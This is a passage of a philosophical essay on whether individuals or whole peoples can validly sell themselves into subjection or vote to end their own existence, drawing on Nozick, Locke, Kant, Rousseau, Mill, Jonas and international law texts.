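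Block's better answer is that slavery does not require the slave to transfer his responsibility. The question is whether the police may stop a master from confining or whipping someone who agreed to it, and knowing who is to blame for the slave's crimes does not settle that. A soldier is responsible for any massacre he takes part in, but his officers still have authority to give him lawful orders. Ellerman is right that responsibility cannot be transferred, but that does not show that the right to command cannot be.

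To rule out slavery as well, Ellerman also needs the premise that the law may not enforce a contract that treats a responsible person as a thing. He accepts that this premise condemns ordinary employment too, since a worker is as responsible for his honest work as he would be for a robbery. His position is consistent, but many people will reject the premise because it condemns employment. Someone can therefore accept most of what Rothbard, Barnett and Ellerman say and still think that a person can validly sell himself for life to a master who may give only lawful orders.

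### A people that sells shares in itself

Nozick describes what might happen if a whole population used this power. He defends only a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. In the chapter "Demoktesis", he imagines how a much more powerful state could grow out of a minimal one by voluntary sales:

1. Some people want more money, so they divide their rights over themselves into a long list (where to live, what to read, whom to marry) and sell shares in some of them.
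2. Buyers treat the shares as a joke at first. Then people start to sell more useful rights, such as the right to decide what drugs the seller may take, how much of his income goes to various purposes, or when he must fight.
3. Hardly anyone becomes a complete slave, but a single owner or small group buys up most of the rights in some people, who feel oppressed. Nozick says this is not unjust, since it came about through voluntary exchange.
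4. Later sellers limit how many shares one buyer may hold. Ownership spreads, until nearly everyone has sold rights in himself and kept one share in each.
5. Shareholders now spend their lives at meetings about one another's hairstyles. At a great convention lasting three days, they trade until each person owns exactly one share in every right over everyone, including himself.
6. A single meeting then makes general rules for everybody, with one vote per person. Attendance is too large, so only people with at least 100,000 votes, mostly from proxies, may come.

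By the end, the people have a modern democratic state with extensive powers over its citizens. Nozick calls it demoktesis, "ownership of the people, by the people, and for the people".

Young people join by signing over all the stock in themselves in return for one share in the corporation. If there are *s* existing shareholders and *n* newcomers, each newcomer gives up full ownership of himself and receives a fraction 1/(*s* + *n*) of each of *s* + *n* people:

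(*s* + *n*) × 1/(*s* + *n*) = 1

People in the story think this is an even trade because they count a share in a stranger's life as worth the same as a share in their own. But in a country of ten million, the newcomer gives up the final say over his own life and gets a ten-millionth of the say over everybody's.

A few of the young refuse to join. Some board members argue that these young people have tacitly consented by growing up under the corporation's protection, but everyone else thinks tacit consent "isn't worth the paper it's not written on". One member argues that parents own the children they make, so the corporation, which owns the parents, owns the children too. The board eventually lets them leave, though no settlement on Mars has lasted more than six months. When they propose to buy land and live on it independently, the shareholders reply that the original rules do not allow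 land to leave the corporation's control.

The claim about parents is a serious problem for anyone who bases ownership on making things. Locke could say that God is the real maker of children, but Nozick notes that this would apply equally to plants and animals, which Locke thinks people can own. Nozick suggests that a follower of Locke look instead for something about persons that prevents their makers from owning them, or for some way that parenthood differs from other kinds of production. Without such an explanation, parents who sold themselves might be able to sell their descendants too.

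The Fraser Institute's *Redistribution and the Growth of the State* (2023) reads the story as showing that a growing state inevitably comes to violate rights. That reading fits the story's treatment of the young people better than it fits the earlier sales, which Nozick presents as arguably unobjectionable. He also denies that an imaginary history of consent can justify a real state. In his view, if the story depends on everyone agreeing and some actual person would not, the state is unjust unless some other history supports it.

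### A slave among ten thousand voters

Nozick follows this with the "Tale of the Slave", nine cases in which the reader is the slave. In the first, a brutal master beats the slave whenever he likes. In the second, the master is kinder and beats the slave only for breaking stated rules. In the third, he shares things out among his slaves according to need and merit. In the fourth, he requires only three days' work a week, and in the fifth, he lets them work for wages in the city provided they send him three-sevenths of what they earn. He can still change that share, call them back in an emergency, and forbid dangerous activities such as mountain climbing.

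In the sixth case, the master lets his 10,000 other slaves decide by vote how to treat everyone, including the reader, who has no vote. In the seventh, the reader may join the discussion. In the eighth, the others will look at his ballot if their own votes tie, which has never happened. In the ninth, they count his vote with theirs. Nozick asks which change made this no longer the story of a slave.

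The ninth case is very close to the eighth, since in both the reader's vote matters only if the other 10,000 split evenly. If each of them voted by tossing a fair coin, that would happen about once in 125 votes, and much less often if most of them leaned the same way. But it does not follow that a voter in a democracy is a slave. A few pages earlier, Nozick says that challenges to draw a line rarely convince anyone, because we can be sure that two cases differ without knowing where between them the difference begins. In the first case, a master gives orders and takes none from anyone, but by the ninth, all the voters live under rules that each of them has an equal part in making.

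The tale is more persuasive as an argument that giving someone a vote does not by itself reduce what others may decide about him, and that a master who becomes kind is still a master. So anyone who defends an irremovable but benevolent ruler on the ground that he validly bought his subjects should admit that they are slaves, and then show that they sold themselves.

### What a majority has to sell

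In the tale, the 10,000 get their power over the reader from a master who already had it. The majority in a free country has no such source. If ten million adults hold a referendum on becoming one ruler's property, and 9.9 million vote yes, the ruler gets at most those 9.9 million. Nobody sold him the other 100,000, or the children. Nozick makes the general point immediately after his remark about slavery, when he says that there are things a person may choose for himself but "no one may choose for another". Block's case for selling oneself also depends on owning what one sells, and my neighbours do not own me. (Whether a majority has some authority that does not come from ownership is a separate question.)

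It isn't even clear that the ruler owns those who voted yes. They were voting on what should happen to the country, and some might have agreed to be ruled only if he would rule everyone. Block's rich man has the father's signature, but if the ballot was secret, the ruler cannot show who voted yes, and so could not prove his title to any particular person.

The people who voted no would also keep their land. Nozick says that if a protection agency could not force outsiders to join, its territory might look like a slice of Swiss cheese, and the ruler's territory would have similar gaps. The ruler might try to trap the no voters by buying all the land around them. Nozick answers this problem with a proviso on acquisition and exchange, which, roughly, prevents people from using property rights to leave others worse off than they would have been if the property had stayed in common use. The proviso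 might also stop a ruler who had been given all the land from telling the next generation to accept his rule or leave, which was a difficulty for Locke and Rousseau.

If people may sell themselves, those who refuse have less protection against pressure to do so. Nozick thinks that supporters of a more powerful state may refuse to trade or socialize with anyone who stays out, and that this boycott violates nobody's rights. If it worked completely, everyone might sign. He doubts that it could last in a large society, because those who refused could deal with one another and pay others to break the boycott. But if it did last, the ruler would have a valid title to people who gave in only because nobody would sell them food. Mill would let them leave when they wanted to, whereas a defender of slavery contracts would have to hold them to what they signed.

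Even if everyone contracted out of a free system, the arrangement would last only as long as the people who signed. Nozick says the system would stop operating only "until the next generation, when others come of age".

A majority could sell everyone only if each person had already given it the power to do so. This might be true in "Demoktesis", where each shareholder has signed over rights in himself to a corporation that decides by vote. If those rights included the right to resell him, a majority could sell all the shareholders to one buyer, and under this view those who voted no would have no valid complaint. But a citizen who has only voted, paid taxes and obeyed the law has not signed over any such rights.

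## Is a people enough like a person for the argument to carry over?

A citizen does not give the majority the right to sell her by voting, paying taxes and obeying the law. But if a people is something over and above its citizens, it may have its own right to govern itself, and the majority might be able to vote that right away without needing her permission, because the right belongs to the people rather than to her. Opponents of the vote can reply that if a people is like a person, whatever stops a person from selling himself may also stop a people from giving up its self-government.

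On the distributive reading, a people's rights are only the rights of its members taken together, while on the corporate reading, a people holds rights distinct from those of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* draws a similar distinction, which it takes from the philosopher Peter Jones, between "their" right and "its" right.

On the distributive reading, citizens can hold a right to self-government jointly, without each having a separate share of it. Suppose heavy traffic makes a city dangerous to walk in. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways is too small to oblige the city to build them, but the interests of all the pedestrians together may be large enough. The pedestrians then jointly hold a right that none of them holds alone. This reasoning follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of collective rights, which fits self-government well.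 One Icelander's wish to live in an independent Iceland could hardly have obliged Denmark to let the country go, but the shared interest of all Icelanders might have.

*Group rights and shared interests* argues that this middle position is unstable. It holds that interests can ground a group right only if the group has an interest that can't be reduced to its members' interests, and accepting such an interest brings back the corporate reading. But some things that people can enjoy only together, such as a common language, are still good for each of them. Self-government seems to be like this. It is hard to see what interest Iceland could have in governing itself if no Icelander had an interest in it.

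### What each reading requires

On the distributive reading, an inalienability argument needs the premise that each member lacks the power to make the transfer, and Locke's claim that members cannot create a power by joining together if none of them has it. It does not have to compare a people with a person. Even if Nozick is right that adults may sell themselves, the argument still protects everyone who did not vote yes.

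The argument gets stronger if citizens hold the right jointly. Nine co-owners cannot sell a house without the tenth, unless he has agreed to let them decide for him. Membership also changes with every birth and death. Dwight Newman, a legal scholar whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, points out that a jointly held right must then keep passing to a different group. He raises this as a difficulty for the joint view, but it is also a problem for the irremovable ruler. The group that voted for him could give up only its own right, and sixty years later he would be ruling a different group.

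On the corporate reading, the argument works only if a people can hold rights of its own and whatever makes a person's right inalienable is also true of a people. The second condition is hard to meet. Locke thought a person's right to life was inalienable because God made us and owns our lives. But he says in §99 of the *Second Treatise of Government* that only the consent of free individuals creates a political society. If making something gives its maker authority over it, the members have authority over their people and may presumably dissolve it.

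The corporate reading also gives the ruler an argument. If a people stays the same as its members change, as Grotius held, a ruler could claim that the people he governs is the one that voted for him, even after every voter has died. The best reply is that a people cannot give away the liberty of its future members. A university can sign a hundred-year lease that binds it after all its present staff have gone, but the lease cannot make future students the landlord's servants. Rousseau's point that children's liberty belongs to them therefore applies on the corporate reading too.

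### When is a group an agent?

*Group Agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) argues that companies, churches and states can be real agents, over and above their members. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) gives three conditions for agency. An agent must represent how things are, encode how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. This standard is low enough that a thermostat can meet it. A company can meet it through its board and accounts, but a crowd of pedestrians that causes a stampede cannot.

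According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, List and Pettit define a person as an agent that can also take part in a system of obligations, by making commitments, honouring them and holding others to theirs. States do this when they sign treaties, so a state can be a person in this sense.

A state and a people may still be different things. In *We the People*, Collins and Lawford-Smith ask whether a liberal democracy's whole polity, including its voters, is the agent that wages its wars and signs its treaties. One thinks it usually is, and the other thinks it usually is not. They agree that the answer depends on how much discretion officials have and how far citizens deliberate together instead of just having their votes counted, and both think the Swiss polity is the Swiss state.

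They also distinguish between choosing among options and deciding what the options are. In a referendum on an irremovable ruler, the voters would choose, but a government or a parliament would probably have drafted the question. If the ballot offered only the ruler or the present government, a people that wanted a better elected government could not vote for one.

Collins and Lawford-Smith count as members of the polity only those who can vote and who enjoy basic liberties. In many states this leaves out children, prisoners and citizens living abroad. So even if the polity is an agent and decides to accept a master, it is deciding for many people who are not part of it. Some peoples also lack a state, such as the Kurds, and the Poles during their long periods without independence. They might hold rights because they have interests as a group, but without a procedure for making decisions they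 could not hand those rights to anyone.

Group agency creates a further problem for the ruler, because a group can decide something none of its members accepts. List shows this with a court of three judges. A defendant is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these claims, so none of them thinks the defendant liable, yet two of the three accept each claim. If the court votes on the claims and derives its verdict from the results, it finds him liable.

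The same thing could happen to a country. Suppose its constitution gives a certain ruler all power if voters agree, in three separate ballots, that he is able, that he is benevolent and that parliament has failed. Three equal blocs of voters might think as follows.

| | He is able | He is benevolent | Parliament has failed | Hand over power? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
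| Bloc B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The ruler wins all three ballots and takes power, although every voter thinks he should not have it. On the corporate reading, the people has consented to him. A defender might accept this, since courts and companies often reach decisions this way and we treat those decisions as binding. But it would be very strange if a country's citizens could permanently lose their freedom through consent that none of them gave.

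List and Pettit can avoid this result. They think something is good only if it is good for individual human beings or other sentient creatures, so they would give groups only those rights that benefit individuals. List also argues, with qualifications, that groups that can bear responsibility need not have rights of their own. On this view, a people has no power to consent on its members' behalf to something that harms them all, and it has no claim to continue if doing so is good for nobody.

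Rovane (2014) objects that List and Pettit cannot be realists about group agents and also keep this special place for human beings. She argues that rational unity is always a product of effort and will, whether in a group or in a single human life. If she is right, peoples are more like persons, but that would not obviously make a people's rights inalienable. If a group's unity depends on its members' efforts, we would need a reason why the members are not allowed to stop making those efforts.

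Ordinary corporate persons suggest that a people may vote to end itself. A chess club with too few players can vote to close, and two companies can vote to merge into a third. Nobody thinks these votes are void because a corporate person cannot consent to its own end. Peoples matter much more than chess clubs, but the reasons that come to mind are the interests of individual members, who would lose their languages, homes and ways of life.

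### Kant on persons and states

Immanuel Kant made parallel claims about persons and states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*, he held that every rational being has an innate right to freedom and a duty to enter a civil condition under a social contract. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, he argues that nobody can contract to stop being a person. The reasoning is roughly this:

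1. Only a person can have obligations under a contract.
2. A slave in the full sense is his master's property, and property has no obligations.
3. So as soon as the contract made someone a slave, it would no longer oblige him to do anything.
4. So nobody can become a slave by contract.

Kant's argument about an individual resembles Rousseau's argument that a people which promises simply to obey dissolves and so owes nothing. Kant's argument is strong against a contract that leaves the slave no legal standing, but weaker against one like Block's, in which the master may give only lawful orders. A servant who can still own things, appeal to a court and refuse to commit a crime remains a person who can owe something.

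Kant's claim about states is in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), where the second of his preliminary articles for peace forbids any state to acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. He is thinking of European dynasties, which gained territory so often through family alliances that he describes states as marrying one another. A state, he says, is not a possession like the ground it occupies. It is a society of human beings, which nobody but itself may command or dispose of. He compares it to a tree with its own roots. To graft it onto another state is to end its existence as a moral person and turn it into a thing. ("Moral person" here means a body that can have rights and duties, not a virtuous one.)

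The claim about states does not follow from the claim about persons. A slavery contract is contradictory because the master wants the slave to go on owing him obedience after losing the standing to owe anything. Two states can merge without this contradiction. The old state's obligations can pass to the new one, as a company's debts pass to its successor, and its citizens remain persons who can have duties under the new state's laws, as East Germans did when East Germany ceased to exist.

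Kant supports the claim about states differently, with the idea of an original contract. He thinks no one can have a right over a people except through the idea that its members united under common laws. A prince who sells his country, or leaves it to someone in his will, acts as if he owned its inhabitants as well as its land. This wrongs each inhabitant, so the argument works on the distributive reading too. Kant also condemns hiring out troops to fight another state's enemy, because it uses subjects up like things.

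This is a convincing case against princes, but it does not cover what a people may do to itself. Kant's wording, that nobody but the state itself may dispose of it, even seems to allow a people to vote to join its neighbour. If the people votes for an irremovable ruler instead, the claim about persons becomes relevant again. The people as a body would have given up every means of deciding anything, so by Kant's reasoning it could not owe the ruler obedience. But this argument has the same gap as Rousseau's, since each member might still owe the ruler something.

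### What international law protects

In resolution 96(I), the UN General Assembly (1946) described genocide as a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups, and compared it to homicide, which denies an individual's right to live. This wording fits the corporate reading, on which the group itself holds the right. But the resolution can be defended on either reading, because destroying a group by killing its members also violates each victim's right to life.

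Homicide is normally something that one person does to another, and the genocides that the General Assembly had in mind were likewise the work of persecutors. The resolution therefore protects a group's existence against others and leaves open whether the group may end it. It does mention one harm that could result either way, which is that humanity loses the group's cultural and other contributions. This gives outsiders a reason to regret a people's disappearance, though hardly a right to forbid it. (The philosopher Hans Jonas claimed much more for humanity as a whole, which he thought had no right to end itself.)

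Article 20 of the *African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights* gives all peoples a right to existence and an "unquestionable and inalienable right to self-determination". Peoples may freely determine their political status, and those that are colonised or oppressed have a right to free themselves from domination. African heads of government adopted the Charter in Nairobi in June 1981, and it took effect in October 1986, according to Kiwanuka's *The Meaning of “People” in the African Charter*.

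In article 20, "inalienable" describes the right to self-determination but not the right to existence. The article therefore supports a people that wants its government back more directly than it supports the view that a people must go on existing. It also makes no exception for oppressed peoples whose grandparents agreed to the arrangement that oppresses them. Under article 19, nothing justifies the domination of one people by another. Taken literally, "nothing" includes the consent of the dominated people, but the rule covers only domination by another people, not by a dictator from among their own.

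An inalienable right to choose one's political status can look paradoxical, because a people might choose a status in which it has no further choices. Resolution 1541, which contains the UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members* (1960), helps here. The General Assembly adopted the principles to settle when states that administered colonies had to send it information about them. The duty ends once a territory has a full measure of self-government, which it can reach in three ways:

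- It can become an independent state.
- It can enter free association with an independent state. Its people must choose this freely, and they keep the freedom to change the territory's status later.
- It can integrate with an independent state. Its people must have free political institutions already, and must choose integration with full knowledge of what will change, in an impartial vote based on universal adult suffrage.

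Only free association expressly lets a territory change its mind later, so integration can apparently be permanent. But integration requires the two peoples to have equal citizenship, equal protection of their rights, and equal opportunities to take part in every branch of government. A people may give up its separate state for an equal share in a larger one. None of the listed options allows it to vote to be ruled without any say. A territory that voted for this would not have a full measure of self-government, however large the majority, and the duty to report on it would continue.

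This is the closest the three texts come to treating a vote for subjection as void, but it isn't very close. The principles determine who must send reports to the UN about colonies. They don't cover established states or whether citizens must obey a ruler. Resolutions of this kind are also mostly recommendations, although states and courts have given some of them considerable weight.

Still, the three texts together suggest that a people may end its separate statehood but not its claim to exist. If the inhabitants of an island voted to integrate with a large country, and that country's government started to kill them a century later, nobody would accept the old referendum as a defence. The islanders would have given up their state, but not their claim not to be killed. None of these texts addresses the separate question of whether the islanders may let their people die out by having no more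 children.

### Six million out of twelve and a half

The most important difference between a person and a people is that a majority decides for others as well as for itself. The man in Feinberg's example who sold himself for a million dollars was the only one who lost his freedom, and he had agreed to lose it. A referendum almost always binds people who did not agree to the result.

Take a country of 12.5 million people, of whom 10 million are adults with a vote and 2.5 million are children. It holds a referendum on an irremovable ruler. Every adult votes, and 60 per cent vote yes. If *A* is the number of adults, *C* the number of children and *y* the share of adults voting yes, the share of the people that has agreed is

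*yA* / (*A* + *C*) = (0.6 × 10 million) / 12.5 million = 0.48

So the ruler has a comfortable majority of the voters but the agreement of only 48 per cent of the people. Four million adults voted against him and nobody asked the 2.5 million children, so he would govern 6.5 million people who never accepted him. He would need the votes of 62.5 per cent of the adults to have the agreement of half the people. Even if every adult voted yes, only 80 per cent of the people would have agreed.

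Assuming full turnout also favours his case. If three-quarters of the adults voted and 60 per cent of those voted yes, 4.5 million people would have agreed, or 36 per cent of the population. No result in this country could match the 100 per cent agreement of a person who sells himself.

Someone could object that if 48 per cent support is too little to authorise a ruler, it is also too little to authorise a tax or a road. Yet parliaments pass taxes and build roads with the support of far fewer than half of all living people, and we think those laws are valid. So 48 per cent support does not by itself void the vote, but it does mean that the ruler cannot rely on the consent of everyone he would govern and needs some other reason why the outvoted must accept the result.

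### What members agreed to when they joined

Locke offers such a reason in §§95–99 of the *Second Treatise of Government*. He says that nobody can come under political power without consenting to it, but that people who agree to form one community also agree to let its majority decide for them. If he is right, the four million consented to the procedure that produced this ruler, even though they did not consent to the ruler himself.

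One of Locke's arguments for majority rule is almost mechanical. A body has to move in one direction, so it must go where the greater force carries it, which is the consent of the majority. This may describe how crowds move, but it doesn't show that the minority has a duty to follow. His argument in §97 is better. If a member had to obey only the decisions he accepted himself, he would be as free as he was before he joined, and his agreement to join would mean nothing.

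Locke adds in §98 that the alternative, unanimity, is next to impossible, because some members will be ill or busy and people's opinions and interests conflict. He says a society that needed everyone's consent for each decision would not outlast its first day, and he compares joining it to Cato's entering the theatre only to walk out again.

These are good reasons for majority rule, but they also limit it. Locke says in §99 that members give the majority all the power "necessary to the ends for which they unite into society". In §95 he describes those ends as comfortable, safe and peaceable living, secure enjoyment of what people own, and protection from outsiders. Similarly, a residents' association may raise its members' fees by majority vote to mend the roof, but it may not sell their furniture, because they did not join for that purpose.

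Under §99 the majority receives only the power necessary for these ends, which is less than all the power that might be useful. So it isn't enough for the ruler's supporters to argue that he would serve these ends better than any parliament, perhaps by keeping the peace, protecting property and making everyone more comfortable. A capable ruler can govern well while the people keeps the right to dismiss him. His supporters would have to show that he can keep people safe only if nobody can ever remove him, and it is hard to imagine how a people could know that in advance.

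A second reply relies on Locke's account of how governments began. He grants that most early peoples put themselves under one man, often without setting any express limits on his power, and he says in §106 that people who have formed a society may set up whatever government they think fit. One of his examples resembles the Campanians' surrender to Rome. When the Ammonites attacked, the people of Gilead went to Jephtha, an outcast from their community, and offered to make him their ruler if he would help them.

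Locke does not think that such peoples gave themselves away. In his view, Jephtha was Israel's general for six years. Locke says that whoever first received such power held it for the public good and safety, whether or not anyone stated this condition. People trusted these rulers because they had not yet seen how princes could develop interests separate from their subjects'. Once they saw this, they looked for ways to restrain their rulers. So a majority may choose a monarch, but his power has the same limit as the majority's own.

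It is also hard to justify using majority rule to end majority rule. Locke argues in §98 that without majority rule a society cannot act as one body and dissolves at once. A vote for an irremovable ruler would be the last decision the majority could impose, so by Locke's test it would dissolve the society. A minority that agreed to majority rule so that the society could keep acting has no obvious duty to accept this result.

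A higher threshold does not remove the problem. Locke lets members agree expressly that some decisions need more than a bare majority, and requiring 90 per cent for an irreversible decision would be sensible. With that threshold, 9 million of the 12.5 million people in the example, or 72 per cent, would have agreed. But a threshold only sets how many votes are needed to use a power that the majority must already have. The members could try to create that power by writing into their founding agreement that a majority may install a permanent master. On Locke's theory that clause would be void, and even on a secular view it could not bind the founders' children.

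Majority rule is more plausible as the basis of a merger between equals. The outvoted minority loses a country it may have loved, possibly for good, but it still has courts, property and an equal vote. The larger state can serve all the ends that Locke lists. This fits resolution 1541, which accepts a vote for integration by universal adult suffrage but also requires equal citizenship afterwards.

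Even then, somebody has to decide whose majority counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that almost any group belongs to a larger one and contains smaller ones, all of which might claim rights. Suppose a million of the people in the example live on an island with its own language, and nearly all the island's voters reject a merger that the mainland supports. The islanders have lost a vote if they are only part of the people, but if they are a people themselves, the mainland has disposed of a country that was not its own, as Kant's princes did.

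## Is voting for extinction the same as voting for slavery?

Extinction differs from slavery because it leaves nobody who could be free or unfree. People under an irremovable ruler go on living and may come to hate him. If a people decides to die out, eventually nobody will be left to obey, complain or regret the decision.

A slave whose contract is void can act on that by running away, but once a people has died out, nobody is left to act on its vote being void. Extinction is still no milder than subjection, since subjects may outlive their ruler or overthrow him. But some reasons against subjection may count against extinction only while some of the people are still alive.

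A people could end itself by killing its members, by forbidding births, or by its adults choosing not to have children. A majority that voted to kill everyone would murder those who voted no, and we can condemn that without any theory of inalienable rights. Cases in which every adult agrees are harder.

### Three arguments about slavery

Locke's argument applies more directly to mass suicide than to slavery. If nobody has the power to take his own life, ten million people who all agree to die don't have it either, and this follows without his principle about transferring powers. But his premise is about destroying existing lives, and a couple who have no children destroy none. Locke does write in the *First Treatise of Government* (§59) that nature wills the continuation of the species. That might count against all of mankind dying out, but hardly against one people dying out while its neighbours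 go on having children. And if we think suicide is sometimes permissible because God doesn't own us, Locke's premise no longer rules out even mass suicide.

Rousseau's claim that a people dissolves when it promises to obey does not apply to a vote for extinction, because the voters are not promising to obey anyone. In book II, chapter 5 of *The Social Contract*, he says that the contract exists to preserve the people who make it, so a majority could not use its authority under the contract to order everyone's death. But he also lets citizens end the contract unanimously, so his strongest objection to extinction concerns the children already born. He allows parents to accept terms for a child only for her own good, which means they may not include her in a mass suicide.

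The children also have a complaint if the people dies out without any killing, because the adults make the decision and the children suffer the worst of it. In the same imaginary country as before, with steady births, lives of eighty years and a voting age of eighteen, 22.5 per cent of the people (18/80) are too young to vote. If births stop on the day of the vote, then sixty-two years later all the voters are dead, and everyone still alive was a child at the time. These people live through the last eighteen years of their country's history with nobody under sixty-two to farm, nurse them or repair the power lines.

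Unlike the subjects of an irremovable ruler, though, these children can reverse the decision when they grow up. Their parents' vote cannot take away their freedom to have children, and if enough of them do, the people survives. If they all decline, every living person has agreed, and no one will be born who hasn't. The share of adults who have agreed can therefore reach 100 per cent after eighteen years and stay there, whereas under a ruler it keeps falling.

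Mill's argument against enforcing the sale of oneself faces a dilemma over suicide. If he thinks a person must keep his future freedom, the argument also forbids suicide, because a dead man has no freedom left. But if his objection is to forcing a person to stay once he wants to leave, it doesn't apply to suicide, because a dead man never wants to leave.

Some of Mill's followers might accept a ban on suicide. His example of an unsafe bridge gives them only a little support. He would let an official seize a man about to step onto the bridge unawares, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river, but a dying patient who has thought about suicide for a year does want to die. To stop her for the sake of her future freedom, the state would have to overrule the kind of choice about her own life that *On Liberty* protects. A follower could avoid this by objecting only to living people being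 unfree. That would permit suicide and still condemn slavery, but it would also give up the objection to extinction.

The alternative reading, that Mill objects to enforcement, fits his text better. It applies to extinction more than it first appears to, because a people that stops having children takes decades to die out. A woman who votes at twenty-five for a ban on births may want a child at thirty-five. If the state then fined or sterilised her, it would be holding her to her earlier choice by force, as it does when it returns a runaway voluntary slave to his master. Mill did think that governments may forbid couples to marry if they cannot support a family, but his reason was the harm to the children and to other workers. That reason would not support a ban on having children who would live well.

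Mill's argument counts against enforcing even a unanimous vote to ban births, but not against people carrying out the decision willingly. Some will regret it when they are too old to have children, which no court can reverse. Mill's warning about irreversible choices is a good reason for them to think carefully beforehand, and perhaps to freeze some embryos, but it doesn't make their choice invalid.

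### A duty to exist

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the ethics of technology, objects to extinction without comparing it to slavery. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English translation 1984), he accepts that an individual may sometimes have a right to commit suicide, but argues that humanity never has one because it has an unconditional duty to exist. In Feinberg's terms, this makes humanity's right to exist mandatory, so humanity could not even waive it.

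Jonas's duty belongs to humanity as a whole. If every Icelander chose to have no more children, billions of people would still be alive elsewhere and nobody would have broken the duty. The duty would therefore apply to a vote by everyone on earth, but not to most votes by a single people.

Jonas does not think that earlier moral theories can establish a duty to ensure that humanity continues. Kant's test asks whether everyone could act on the same principle without contradiction, but Jonas (1972) points out in *Technology and Responsibility* that the idea of humanity ending involves no contradiction. He also cannot appeal to the rights of future people, because they will never exist if humanity dies out. He concludes that the duty's "ultimate grounding can only be metaphysical". He also thinks that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighs happiness.

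The argument in his book, which Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, reconstructs in detail, runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever is good in itself ought to exist.
2. The capacity to have purposes is good in itself.
3. Human beings have this capacity in its highest form, because they can choose their own purposes.
4. So human beings ought to exist.
5. If something that ought to exist comes under our power, we have a duty to preserve it.
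6. Modern technology has put humanity's existence under our power.
7. So we have a duty to preserve humanity.

Jonas calls step 2 an axiom and supports it by arguing that anyone who denies it contradicts himself. In his view, someone who seeks release from all purposes, as in the doctrine of nirvana, has made that release his purpose. But a smoker can want to stop craving cigarettes without thinking it good that he has wants. Likewise, a person can use his capacity for purposes without believing the world would be worse if nobody had it.

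The more basic objection is that Jonas assumes what he has to prove. For him, to call something good in itself is already to say that it ought to exist. So when he calls the human capacity to have purposes good in itself, he assumes what someone who sees nothing wrong with extinction denies. Tiarsmith adds that people need this capacity to do evil as well as good, so it may be valuable only as a means.

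Jonas also appeals to a newborn baby, whose mere breathing, he thinks, calls on the people around her to take care of her. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) objects that some people may feel no such call. A more serious difficulty is that the baby already exists, so we can be certain that someone must feed her without thinking her parents had a duty to conceive her.

In a later essay, Jonas starts from the claim that human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for others. He thinks that having this ability obliges us to make sure that somebody will always have it. He admits that this is not a proof, because it depends on an intuition that responsibility has a special value.

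Tiarsmith rejects Jonas's arguments but still thinks the duty exists. In his view, we cannot hold that a moral principle binds everyone and also be indifferent to whether anyone will exist to follow it. But the rules of chess bind everyone who plays without requiring that people keep playing, and morality could be similar. His argument about what we owe future generations is better. If we must leave them a decent world but need not have any descendants, we could escape our obligation by ruining the world so thoroughly that nobody could be born in it. That does seem absurd, but mainly because it would be terrible for everyone already alive. A couple who know that any child of theirs would live in agony can avoid wronging a child by not having one, and we don't accuse them of evading their duty.

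### When nobody has children

Jonas addresses his imperative to public policy, not private conduct, so it is unclear who breaks it if humanity dies out without anyone making a policy. Suppose every adult on earth freely decides not to have children. Some prefer their work, some like quiet and some never meet the right person. Nobody pressures anyone else, and the last human dies about a century later.

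None of these people has alienated a right. A woman who chooses not to have children keeps her right to have them for as long as she lives. She hasn't even waived it, since she hasn't given anyone permission to do anything. If humanity has a right to exist, it keeps that right until its last member dies, just as Feinberg's patient keeps his right to life.

Calling these decisions void also seems to achieve little, because there would still be no children. To get any, somebody would have to force women to bear them, which would put their bodies at another's disposal in much the way that makes slavery objectionable. So the idea of an inalienable right gives us no objection to universal childlessness, only to the most direct way of preventing it.

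A defender of Jonas could say that humanity needs only a few thousand willing parents, whom governments could pay generously. That would usually solve the problem, but in this example nobody accepts the money.

Universal childlessness might still be wrong. Rousseau thought it absurd that all the citizens together could not do what each may do alone, but this reasoning isn't reliable. Any nurse in a hospital may resign, but if they all resign tonight, their patients will die. The youngest people alive when births stop are a little like the patients, because they will need care when there is nobody younger to provide it. So everyone else has a duty to prepare, perhaps by saving food and building machines that need little maintenance. This objection no longer applies if they prepare well.

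Extinction is less clearly wrong apart from how it happens. James Lenman, in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), argues that since humanity must end at some time, it is hard to find an impersonal reason why it should end later rather than sooner. He thinks the better reasons come from what particular generations care about. The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks the most important reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects the impartial reasons to favour extinction eventually, so our descendants may have to choose between those reasons and their own attachments and projects.

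These views fit universal childlessness well, because the people who have the attachments make the choice. But those people may misjudge what they would lose. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* that humanity's survival matters more to us in one respect than our own. He thinks that if we knew humanity was about to disappear, we would find it much harder to see other things as worth doing. A cancer researcher might wonder why she should start a project that will take fifty years. People who happily choose childlessness at thirty might not discover this until they are sixty.

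Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
- Existing people would suffer pain or death.
- It would involve various psychological traumas.

She argues that only the last two count for a contractualist, who holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People who never exist have no complaint, and the loss of civilisation is a complaint only if it is bad for someone. In the example of universal childlessness, nobody has to suffer pain or an early death, which leaves only trauma. Adults can accept that risk for themselves but not for their children. Subjection is different on this theory because every generation born under the ruler has its own complaint against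 him.

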